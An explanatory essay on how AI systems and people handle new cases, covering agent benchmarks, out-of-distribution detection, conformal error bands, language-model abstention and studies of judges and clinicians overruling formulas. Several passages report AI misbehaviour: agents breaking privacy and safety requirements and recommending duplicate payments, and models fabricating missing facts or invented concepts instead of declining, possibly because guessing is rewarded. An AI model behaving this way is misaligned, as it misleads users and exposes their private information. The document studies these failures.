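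Forecasting tournaments have produced similar results. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 cup, and an AI system has since won one of the cups.

Winning a forecasting tournament is impressive, but part of a machine's advantage may be that it can work all day. Tournament scoring rewards forecasters who answer every question and revise their answers as news arrives, which a person with a job doesn't have time to do. A single tournament also has few enough questions that luck can affect the top rankings. And forecasting systems use news reports, so they benefit from the judgement of the journalists and experts who produced them.

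More important for the argument about novelty, most questions are about familiar kinds of event, such as whether a bill will pass by June or whether a company's share price will close above a certain level. The outcome is new, but there are plenty of earlier bills and share prices. Similarly, a credit score predicts whether a new applicant will do something that thousands of people have done before.

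### Errands with conflicting records

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that can prove theorems can also manage everyday tasks, such as a dinner reservation. Its 100 tasks were based on more than ten million real requests to AI assistants. The models worked as *agents*, which can open files, use applications and take actions. Each task came with a collection of emails, calendars, receipts, chats and saved web pages, typically around 188 files, and some of these were out of date or contradicted each other. The researchers ran twelve models in five harnesses in November 2026, for a total of 53,100 attempts.

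GPT-6 Astra scored highest, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, passed 47%. The choice of harness changed scores by only about two points on average, far less than on ARC-AGI-3, although it changed one model's score by 18 points.

In one task, the user wanted a restaurant that all his guests could reach, afford and eat at. An old listing showed one restaurant as open, but an email showed that it was closed for a private party. Another restaurant had two branches, and the available table was at the more distant one. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported it, which the user had asked for.

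The median task has 7.5 criteria, and an attempt fails if it misses any of them, so a recommendation with a missing reference gets the same failing mark as one that sends eight people to a closed restaurant. In 77 of the 100 tasks, at least one criterion concerns naming sources. The overall pass rate is therefore a weaker measure of whether agents can sort out conflicting records than it seems.

Some of the other failures are harder to excuse. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, says that agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and in another task recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, and even in about 10% of those that got the result right. In a task about booking a clinic appointment, for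 example, the agent had to use a private calendar entry to find a time without mentioning the entry in its reply. No single file states that rule, but a person would infer it from what people usually want to keep to themselves, which is the kind of thing Collins called collective knowledge.

OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks gives a more favourable result. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, Astra scored 80%, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The scores on the two tests could differ because OpenAI built this one and sells the model, but also because its method removes much of the uncertainty about what the user wants. OpenAI asked users to write down the task, the personal background they would give the model and the criteria for a good answer, and it accepted only people who could show that they knew what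 a right answer looked like. The two tests also differ in their tasks and marking, so the gap between 62.5% and 80% doesn't measure the effect of unclear instructions.

The best way to measure that effect would be to run each task twice, as with the altered questions, once with tidy records and once with conflicting ones. *ClawForge* (2026) does part of this by generating tasks in which the agent finds earlier, conflicting work. It points out that most tests of agents start from a clean state. Leading models differed considerably on these tasks and failed in different ways.

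Task length is a separate difficulty from unclear goals, though the two are easy to confuse. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in which the best system passed 26.2% of the tasks and the systems averaged 2.6% on the hardest group. Those tasks have many steps, so an agent can know exactly what to achieve and still go wrong along the way. These results come from models older than Astra and may not last. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that agents' success rate on OSWorld, a test of tasks on an ordinary computer, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

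### When nothing can check the answer

These tests cover different sorts of novelty, and in each of them somebody has already settled part of the problem.

| Test | What is new | What the tester has settled | What decides whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered questions | Details of a familiar question | The question | An answer key |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and the aim of a game | A small world with cheap moves | The game |
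| Open Erdős problems | The solution | The statement to prove or disprove | A proof that others can check |
| Forecasting tournaments | The outcome | The event and the deadline | What happens |
| Everyday errands | The particular mix of records | A short request | Criteria the agent doesn't see |

Most of the novelty in these tests comes from combining familiar parts in new ways. None of the tests shows how a system handles an event that nobody had listed, since even a forecasting question must specify the event in advance.

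The last column helps to explain why a system can be so strong in mathematics and still mishandle an errand. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n,$$

which is about 92% for 50 attempts. Without a checker, the system has 50 candidates and no way to choose between them, so its chance stays at 5%. The same is true in training. Developers can let a model attempt a million mathematical problems and strengthen whatever led to correct answers, but to do this for errands they need something that recognises a good one, and for many errands only the user could say.

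On this view, the problem of flight resembles the mathematical problems. The Wrights had a clear aim and a clear check, since a machine either stays in the air or doesn't. But their tests were slow, expensive and dangerous, and it took an unusual belief in flight to continue them. Current systems do best where checks are quick and cheap. The results so far provide little evidence about whether one would have chosen to spend years on flight when nearly everyone thought it hopeless.

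Many ordinary decisions lack a clear aim. A lender who tells an AI agent to sort out a customer's missed payments hasn't said whether she would rather get the money quickly or keep the customer. The agent could write excellent letters to the customer without learning which the lender prefers. It would have to notice that the instruction was unclear and ask her.

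## Whether a model can tell that a case is new

An agent needs some signal that an instruction is unclear before it can ask about it. Other models need a similar signal for new cases, so that a case can go to a person or wait for more information. Otherwise, the model returns an answer that looks like all its other answers. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from a model that drafts X-ray reports. When its developers showed it a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, the model confidently labelled the object a prosthesis. Nobody had trained it to recognise apples, but it could have reported an unidentified object.

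Most methods for detecting unfamiliar cases give each case a single score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers often evaluate these methods by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one.

### The model's own confidence

A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each of its $K$ classes and turns the scores into probabilities:

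$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)}+\dots+e^{f_K(x)}}$$

The simplest detector flags a case if the largest of these probabilities is low. But the probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so they show only which class fits best, assuming one of them is right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has a feature distinguishing cats from dogs. In their tests of 14 image models, thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass also let through, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones. The detector also wrongly flags familiar photographs of several objects, because the top probability is low when more than one label is correct.

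A model's confidence can even be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to name the instruments in gallbladder operations. When it labelled an image "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic kidney operations on pigs, which use different instruments.

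### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence results from the structure of a common type of network. Its units, called ReLUs, output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

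Take a case $x$ and multiply all its recorded values by a growing number $\alpha$. The case moves outward in a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on,

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The gap between the top score and any other grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top probability approaches 1. If there are two classes and the gap equals $\alpha$, the top probability is 73% at $\alpha=1$, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region.

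A credit formula that uses the raw amount of debt behaves the same way. For an applicant with ten times the largest debt on record, it may give a default probability close to 100%, and that near-certainty comes only from the shape of the formula.

Other designs avoid this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues show that a network that scores a case by its closeness to individual training cases gives every class about the same probability when the case is far from all of them. They also reduced overconfidence in ReLU networks by training them to give low-confidence predictions on random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably becomes the most probable far from the training data.

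Many new cases, however, are not very different from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another of their experiments, training on outliers cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which a useful model should classify correctly.

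### Distance from familiar cases

Before a network computes its scores, it turns the case into a list of numbers, $e(x)$, called its internal representation. The builder can calculate the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, along with a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much familiar cases vary around these averages. The distance of a new case is then

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

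The matrix gives a large weight to small departures in directions where familiar cases hardly vary. The detector flags the case if it is far from every class.

A method can only detect a new case from a network's representation if the representation contains whatever makes the case unusual, and training does little to preserve features that don't help with the network's task. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. It represented the dogs much like cats, and a distance-based method had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Larger networks keep more detail, but the improvement with size is slow. Any method based on the representation of the largest network they tested would still have had an error of over 5% on a hard set of images.

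Distance does better on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods on 14 datasets of microscope slides, surgical videos and brain scans. For unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, top probability had an average AUROC of 0.53. Distance in the network's last internal layer reached 0.79, and a version that combined all the layers reached 0.96.

The 0.96 probably overstates how well this version would detect a new disease. It sets its weights using examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital wouldn't have for a disease that doesn't exist yet. It also relies on the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, and these look different from one scanner to another. A hospital would image a new disease with the scanner it already has, and the version did much worse on slides from the same scanner and institution where only the type of cell was new.

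### Disagreement among models

A builder can also train several networks on the same records from different random starting points. Each network $m$ of $M$ predicts a value $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ for its error. With $\bar\mu(x)$ as the average prediction, the combined variance is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)+\frac1M\sum_{m}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the networks' answers differ. Where there are plenty of records, training on them makes the answers similar. Where there are few, the answers can differ, but they may still be similar because the networks share a design and a history. Li and colleagues add that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though an unfamiliar case remains just as unfamiliar.

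Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested whether models' estimates of their own uncertainty stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions. They used seven engineering datasets to test 12 methods of producing ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The test conditions ranged from familiar to progressively harder, such as concrete older than any in the training data. The ranges from a group of five neural networks contained 96% of true values in familiar conditions and 60% in the hardest. These ranges tended to be wider where the errors were larger, but they weren't wide enough.

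### Error bands from past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets an error band directly from past errors and works with any model. In its simplest form, the builder:

1. sets aside some past cases, say 99, and fits the model to the rest;
2. records how far each prediction for those 99 cases was from the truth;
3. sorts the errors by size and, for 90% coverage, takes the 90th smallest;
4. adds and subtracts that amount from every new prediction.

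If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, however poor the model is.

Suppose a model's errors in house prices follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars. A 90% band extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so a house valued at 300,000 gets a range from 283,550 to 316,450. Then the market becomes erratic, and the standard deviation doubles to 20,000. The band now extends only 0.82 standard deviations each way, and

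$$P(|\text{error}|\le 16{,}450)=2\,\Phi(0.82)-1\approx 0.59,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal value is below $z$. The band misses 41 houses in 100 instead of 10. The screen still shows a range of the same width with "90%" beside it.

Coverage can also fall under covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that bands become too narrow overall when harder cases become more common. At the lender's new branch, for example, where half the customers are self-employed, a band that covers 92% of salaried customers and 72% of self-employed ones would cover 82% of all customers instead of 90%.

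In tests by Lawal and colleagues, the ranges from conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset in familiar conditions. In the hardest conditions, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave a range, conformal or not. Adjusting the methods' settings on familiar data improved performance on that data, but those gains were almost unrelated to performance in the hardest conditions.

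Decision trees, which sort cases into groups and predict from past cases in each group, give the same answer for everything beyond the edge of the data. Tree methods trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing. The actual average was 25.4. Adding a conformal band didn't help, and these methods covered at most 4% of the true values. On data from ship engines, a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain with distance from past cases, produced bands that were too wide. With one setting, its bands covered every true value but were twice as wide as the whole range of actual values.

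One conformal method could decline to give a range. It weights past errors by how much more common similar cases are in the new data, and gives the new case a weight too. If the new case's weight is too large a share of the total, no finite range is justified and the method declines. On the five datasets where conditions went beyond those in the training data, it declined 98% of cases, which is the right response to having no relevant records. But on the concrete dataset it gave ranges for only 3% of cases, and just 67% of those ranges contained the true value.

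### A changed link leaves the inputs alone

All of these detectors look at inputs. Suppose a government ends a scheme that helped borrowers who lost their jobs. The next applicants have the same debts and incomes as before, but more of them will default. Let $A(x)$ be 1 if a detector flags an applicant and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier notation, $q(x)=p(x)$, so

$$\sum_x q(x)A(x)=\sum_x p(x)A(x).$$

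The detector flags exactly as many applicants as before, and no cleverer choice of $A$ can change that.

In practice, inputs and their link to outcomes often change together. Lawal and colleagues used readings from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street, training on data from before December 2004 and testing on the winter that followed. On any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the later readings lay outside the earlier range. But the sensor's response to carbon monoxide had changed, and one method's predicted ranges covered only 69% to 74% of the true values in each month from December to March. The method that could decline to give a prediction did so for 68% of the winter readings, presumably because the measurements now occurred in unusual combinations. It covered 95% of the rest, but the theory doesn't guarantee that coverage when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed.

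Once outcomes arrive, they can reveal that a link has changed. In the house-price example, if the band were still correct, there would be about a 1% chance that six or more of 20 sale prices would fall outside it. If the errors had doubled, the chance would be about 89%. Twenty sales would therefore usually be enough to detect the change, but a company that renovates houses before reselling them might wait months for those sales.

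*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten ways to predict a model's accuracy on new data without waiting for outcomes, using 29 test datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes in the data, such as artificial image corruption, but not reliably for complex real ones. A system that acts can detect a change sooner, because it receives the results of its actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. Changes in how the craft responded to its controls were harder, and there was a trade-off between detection and the delay before an alarm.

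### Language models that should decline

A language model can say that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One type of question asks how much medicine to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than versions without it, and often made up the missing facts even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved, but fail to decline when it can't. This may be a side effect of rewarding correct answers, since a model can earn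 the reward by guessing but not by saying "I don't know".

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on at least one related test. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, asks each model roughly 6,000 factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test, only three models scored above zero at its launch. The shares below are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores. The GPT-5.5 figures use scores Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026, and the last two rows use its October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

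| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than it looks. But Fable, the most accurate model, improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. On the questions it didn't get right, it still gave a wrong answer about two times in three instead of declining. Carbon answered fewer correctly and declined far more often. It is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

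A low rate of wrong answers proves little by itself, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist, and found that models that declined more often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed.

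### How well people recognise unfamiliar cases

People would have an advantage if they noticed when a case was outside their experience. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and concerns difficult cases, which are not always new, since a doctor can find a familiar disease hard to diagnose.

In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed 65% of easy cases correctly and 40% of difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. On the difficult cases, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Feedback didn't help with those cases, and *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* also found no benefit from showing doctors the right answers.

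Wanting help with a case is closer to flagging it, as a detector does. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, hospital doctors in training wanted to consult another source for 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. If wanting help is treated as a warning of a mistake, its AUROC is about 0.55, close to the 0.53 for using a model's top probability to detect unfamiliar medical images. The two figures can't be used to rank doctors against models, because the first is for detecting mistakes and the second is for detecting unfamiliar images.

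Confidence is some guide to accuracy. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial melanoma, highly confident diagnoses were right 76% to 80% of the time at every level of experience. Physiotherapists in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* rated their confidence at 76 for an easy case and 63 for a difficult one. But no more than 42% of them chose the same diagnosis for the difficult case, so if only one diagnosis was correct, most of them were wrong.

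*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* suggests that judging a diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making it. A doctor who has never learned to recognize a sign won't notice it, much as the network trained on cats failed to detect that dogs were different.

People have sources of warning that the model lacks. The nurses at Michigan noticed without any detector that something was wrong with the sepsis alerts, and a loan officer can hear that a factory is closing before anyone has defaulted. Such news can reveal a change in how the model's inputs relate to the outcome, which the inputs themselves would never show. But these examples don't show how often people miss such changes or raise false alarms. A fair test would give experts and models the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, allow both to refer cases for help, and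 count the referrals that were justified.

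## When human judgement improves on a model

A person who notices that a case is unusual still has to decide it better than the model would. For almost a century, researchers have compared people's predictions with those of formulas, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the Illinois parole board, published a formula that gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. It predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. Recht describes how Burgess compared the formula with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions of success were right 86% of the time for the formula, and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time for the formula, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer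 "uncertain", whereas the formula made a prediction for every man.

Meehl's 1954 book collected more comparisons of this kind, with much the same result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in under 6%, according to Recht. There was little difference in the rest, roughly half of the studies.

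According to Kuncel (2013), earlier reviews found that people are effective at collecting information but less effective at combining it into a decision.

### Why averages favour a formula

Recht argues that Meehl's terms almost guarantee this result. Both sides had the same information, and Meehl scored them on their average performance over many cases. If two prisoners have identical records, the best prediction for both is the rate at which people with that record break their parole, and a formula fitted to past cases estimates this rate directly.

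Suppose 30% of the men with a certain record violate parole. A formula that gives each of them a 30% chance has an average squared error of 0.21. A psychiatrist gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half 50%. If he divided them by a hunch unrelated to whether they violate, both halves violate at 30% and his error is 0.25. If he noticed something that does predict violations, and the halves violate at 10% and 50%, his error is 0.17. His guesses therefore improve on the formula only if he knows something relevant that isn't in the record.

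Recht's argument holds only if the future resembles the past, and it doesn't cover open-ended questions, where Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable. It also can't fully explain the evidence. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), point out that the formulas in Meehl's studies used only part of the information the clinicians had. The clinicians could have outperformed the formulas by using the rest, but they mostly didn't.

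One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that imitated that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula always gives the same answer for the same test results, whereas a person may give a different one on another day. Kahneman and Klein see this inconsistency as the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result.

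### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example in favour of the clinician. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows this will lower her prediction almost to zero. The table doesn't include injuries, so its prediction stays at 90%.

The clinician doesn't need records of how Glotz behaves with a broken leg, because she knows what a broken leg does to anyone's plans. The table doesn't cover this case, but she understands it, just as the loan officer understood the factory closure reported on the radio.

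Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but he argued that one can still count how often they are right when they claim to have found an exception. If a clinician does worse than the table even on those cases, he wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him." A broken leg is an unusually clear exception. A clinician might also overrule the table because Glotz seemed bored with films last week, and we would have to count how often such guesses were right to know whether they were any good.

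### How much a hidden fact must be worth

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $x$ the recorded signs and $u$ the facts that only the person can see. At best, the model predicts the average outcome for cases with signs $x$, written $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$. The person takes both $x$ and $u$ into account but adds noise $\varepsilon$, so her prediction is

$$h=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,u]+\varepsilon.$$

Assume that the noise averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the case. The expected squared errors are then

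$$\text{model: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,u)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,u]\mid x)\big],$$

$$\text{person: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,u)\big]+\sigma^2.$$

The term they share is uncertainty that neither can remove. The person is therefore more accurate exactly when

$$\sigma^2<\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,u]\mid x)\big].$$

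The right-hand side is what the hidden facts are worth. It is the average squared distance by which they move the best prediction.

Suppose a model and a nurse each predict how many days patients will stay in hospital. In 5% of cases, the nurse knows something decisive, such as that the patient has nobody at home to look after him. This knowledge moves the best prediction by about 6.3 days, which reduces the expected squared error by about 40. In the other cases, what she knows moves the best prediction by about 1.4 days and reduces the expected squared error by about 2. Her predictions also contain noise with a variance of 9, so they typically stray by about three days for no good reason.

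On average, her extra knowledge is worth $0.05\times40+0.95\times2=3.9$. This is less than 9, so she is less accurate than the model overall. In the decisive 5% she is much more accurate, because 40 is far more than 9. The hospital could combine the two in several ways, with the following results if her noise follows a normal curve:

| How the hospital makes its prediction | Average squared error that better use of $x$ and $u$ would avoid |
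|---|---|
| Nurse in every case | 9.0 |
| Nurse whenever she and the model differ by more than five days | 6.4 |
| Model in every case | 3.9 |
| Weighted average, 30% nurse and 70% model | 2.7 |
| Nurse in the decisive 5%, model otherwise | 2.4 |

The nurse makes things worse if she overrides the model only when they strongly disagree. Out of 100 patients, she would override it for about three of the five decisive ones and about 13 others. For most of those 13, the disagreement is large because of random error in her own judgement. In this example, knowing that nobody is at home is therefore a good reason to override the model, but a strong feeling that it is wrong is a poor one.

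The weighted average shows that someone less accurate than the model can still have useful information. But a statistician has to set the weights, and the method works only if the nurse's errors aren't consistently too high or too low.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, describes judges similarly. A judge may see a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, which the algorithm can't. She may also respond to his demeanour or her own tiredness, which tell her little or nothing about what he will do.

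### When experience makes an intuition reliable

Kahneman and Klein agreed that an intuition is likely to be sound only when the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had largely studied the successes of experts such as firefighters.

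Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some of the signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A training programme then taught the signs to new nurses. Once researchers have described such signs, a hospital could also record them for a model, so an expert's advantage over a model may be temporary.

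Other environments offer few useful cues however long a person works in them. Experts' long-term political forecasts, for example, were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. One early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

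A completely new case can't meet the condition about learning, because nobody has had practice with it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Experienced firefighters may still have an intuition about such a building, and it may feel as compelling as one that comes from skill.

But the two conditions apply only to intuition, and people can also reason about a case. A case can also be new in most respects and familiar in the one that matters, as with Glotz's leg. Kahneman and Klein add that part of an expert's skill is recognising when a situation is abnormal. How much this helps depends on the choices available. A fire commander who senses that something is wrong can pull his crew out without predicting what the fire will do next. A judge who finds a defendant puzzling has no such safe option,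 since she must either release him or keep him in jail.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions are a good test of private information because the law in many places limits what a judge may consider. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large American city, where judges had to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct meant failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judge decided.

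The judges often overruled the algorithm. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained, according to NBER's research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she is equally good at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Selective labels meant that some of these outcomes were missing, but the court assigned cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate them from other judges' releases.

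The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on the record, so the difference had to come from how they used unrecorded information. To check this, Angelova and colleagues fitted a formula to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had. The better judges outperformed the formula that imitated them, which suggests that they made good use of information it lacked. The other judges did worse than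 their imitation, as Goldberg's clinicians had, which suggests that their departures from it were mostly noise.

Some of this noise arose because the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct. They also became stricter after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points in the periods that followed, although that case had no bearing on the defendants in front of them. The better judges didn't react this way. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

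The study had only 62 judges, so 10% is about six people, and the description of what made them better is tentative. A court also couldn't easily have picked them out in advance, because their skill showed up mainly in the results of their decisions. And the study averages over all of a judge's overrides, so it doesn't show whether the weaker judges also did badly in the rare cases where they knew of something as decisive as a broken leg.

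The results also don't apply to every algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. Judges without the score made fewer mistakes about reoffending than they would have made by following its recommendations. Other researchers had found large potential gains from a more advanced algorithm in another setting, so whether an override helps depends partly on the quality of the model that the judge overrules.

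### Staff who saw the wrong score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided evidence for human judgement. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating.

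The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had sometimes shown the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined how staff had handled 11,802 reports. If staff had followed the displayed score, they would have treated reports showing the same score alike, whether or not it was correct.

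Staff did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They also investigated the riskiest reports at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. Scores that were too high were harder to correct. Staff investigated 57% of the reports that the system had mistakenly marked as needing approval to close, compared with 66% of all the reports it had marked that way.

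The investigations gave some support to the staff's choices. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15, social workers opened a case or provided services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations. These were decisions by other people at the agency, so they don't prove the children were in danger, but they make it less likely that the staff were guessing.

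De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that experienced people with their own source of information can catch some of the errors caused by a faulty input, apparently without knowing that there is a fault. This isn't evidence that people handle novel cases well. The staff could still look up the correct records and had heard the call, so they had the correct $x$ in the formula, which the model lacked. Many had also learned to judge reports before the model existed. The correct score is itself only a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't guarantee a good decision.

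### Experiments with people and AI together

The bail and hotline studies each concern one organisation and one model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

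The researchers compared results across different tasks using Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23). On average, a hospital that could choose freely would have done better to use only the doctor or only the machine, whichever performed better.

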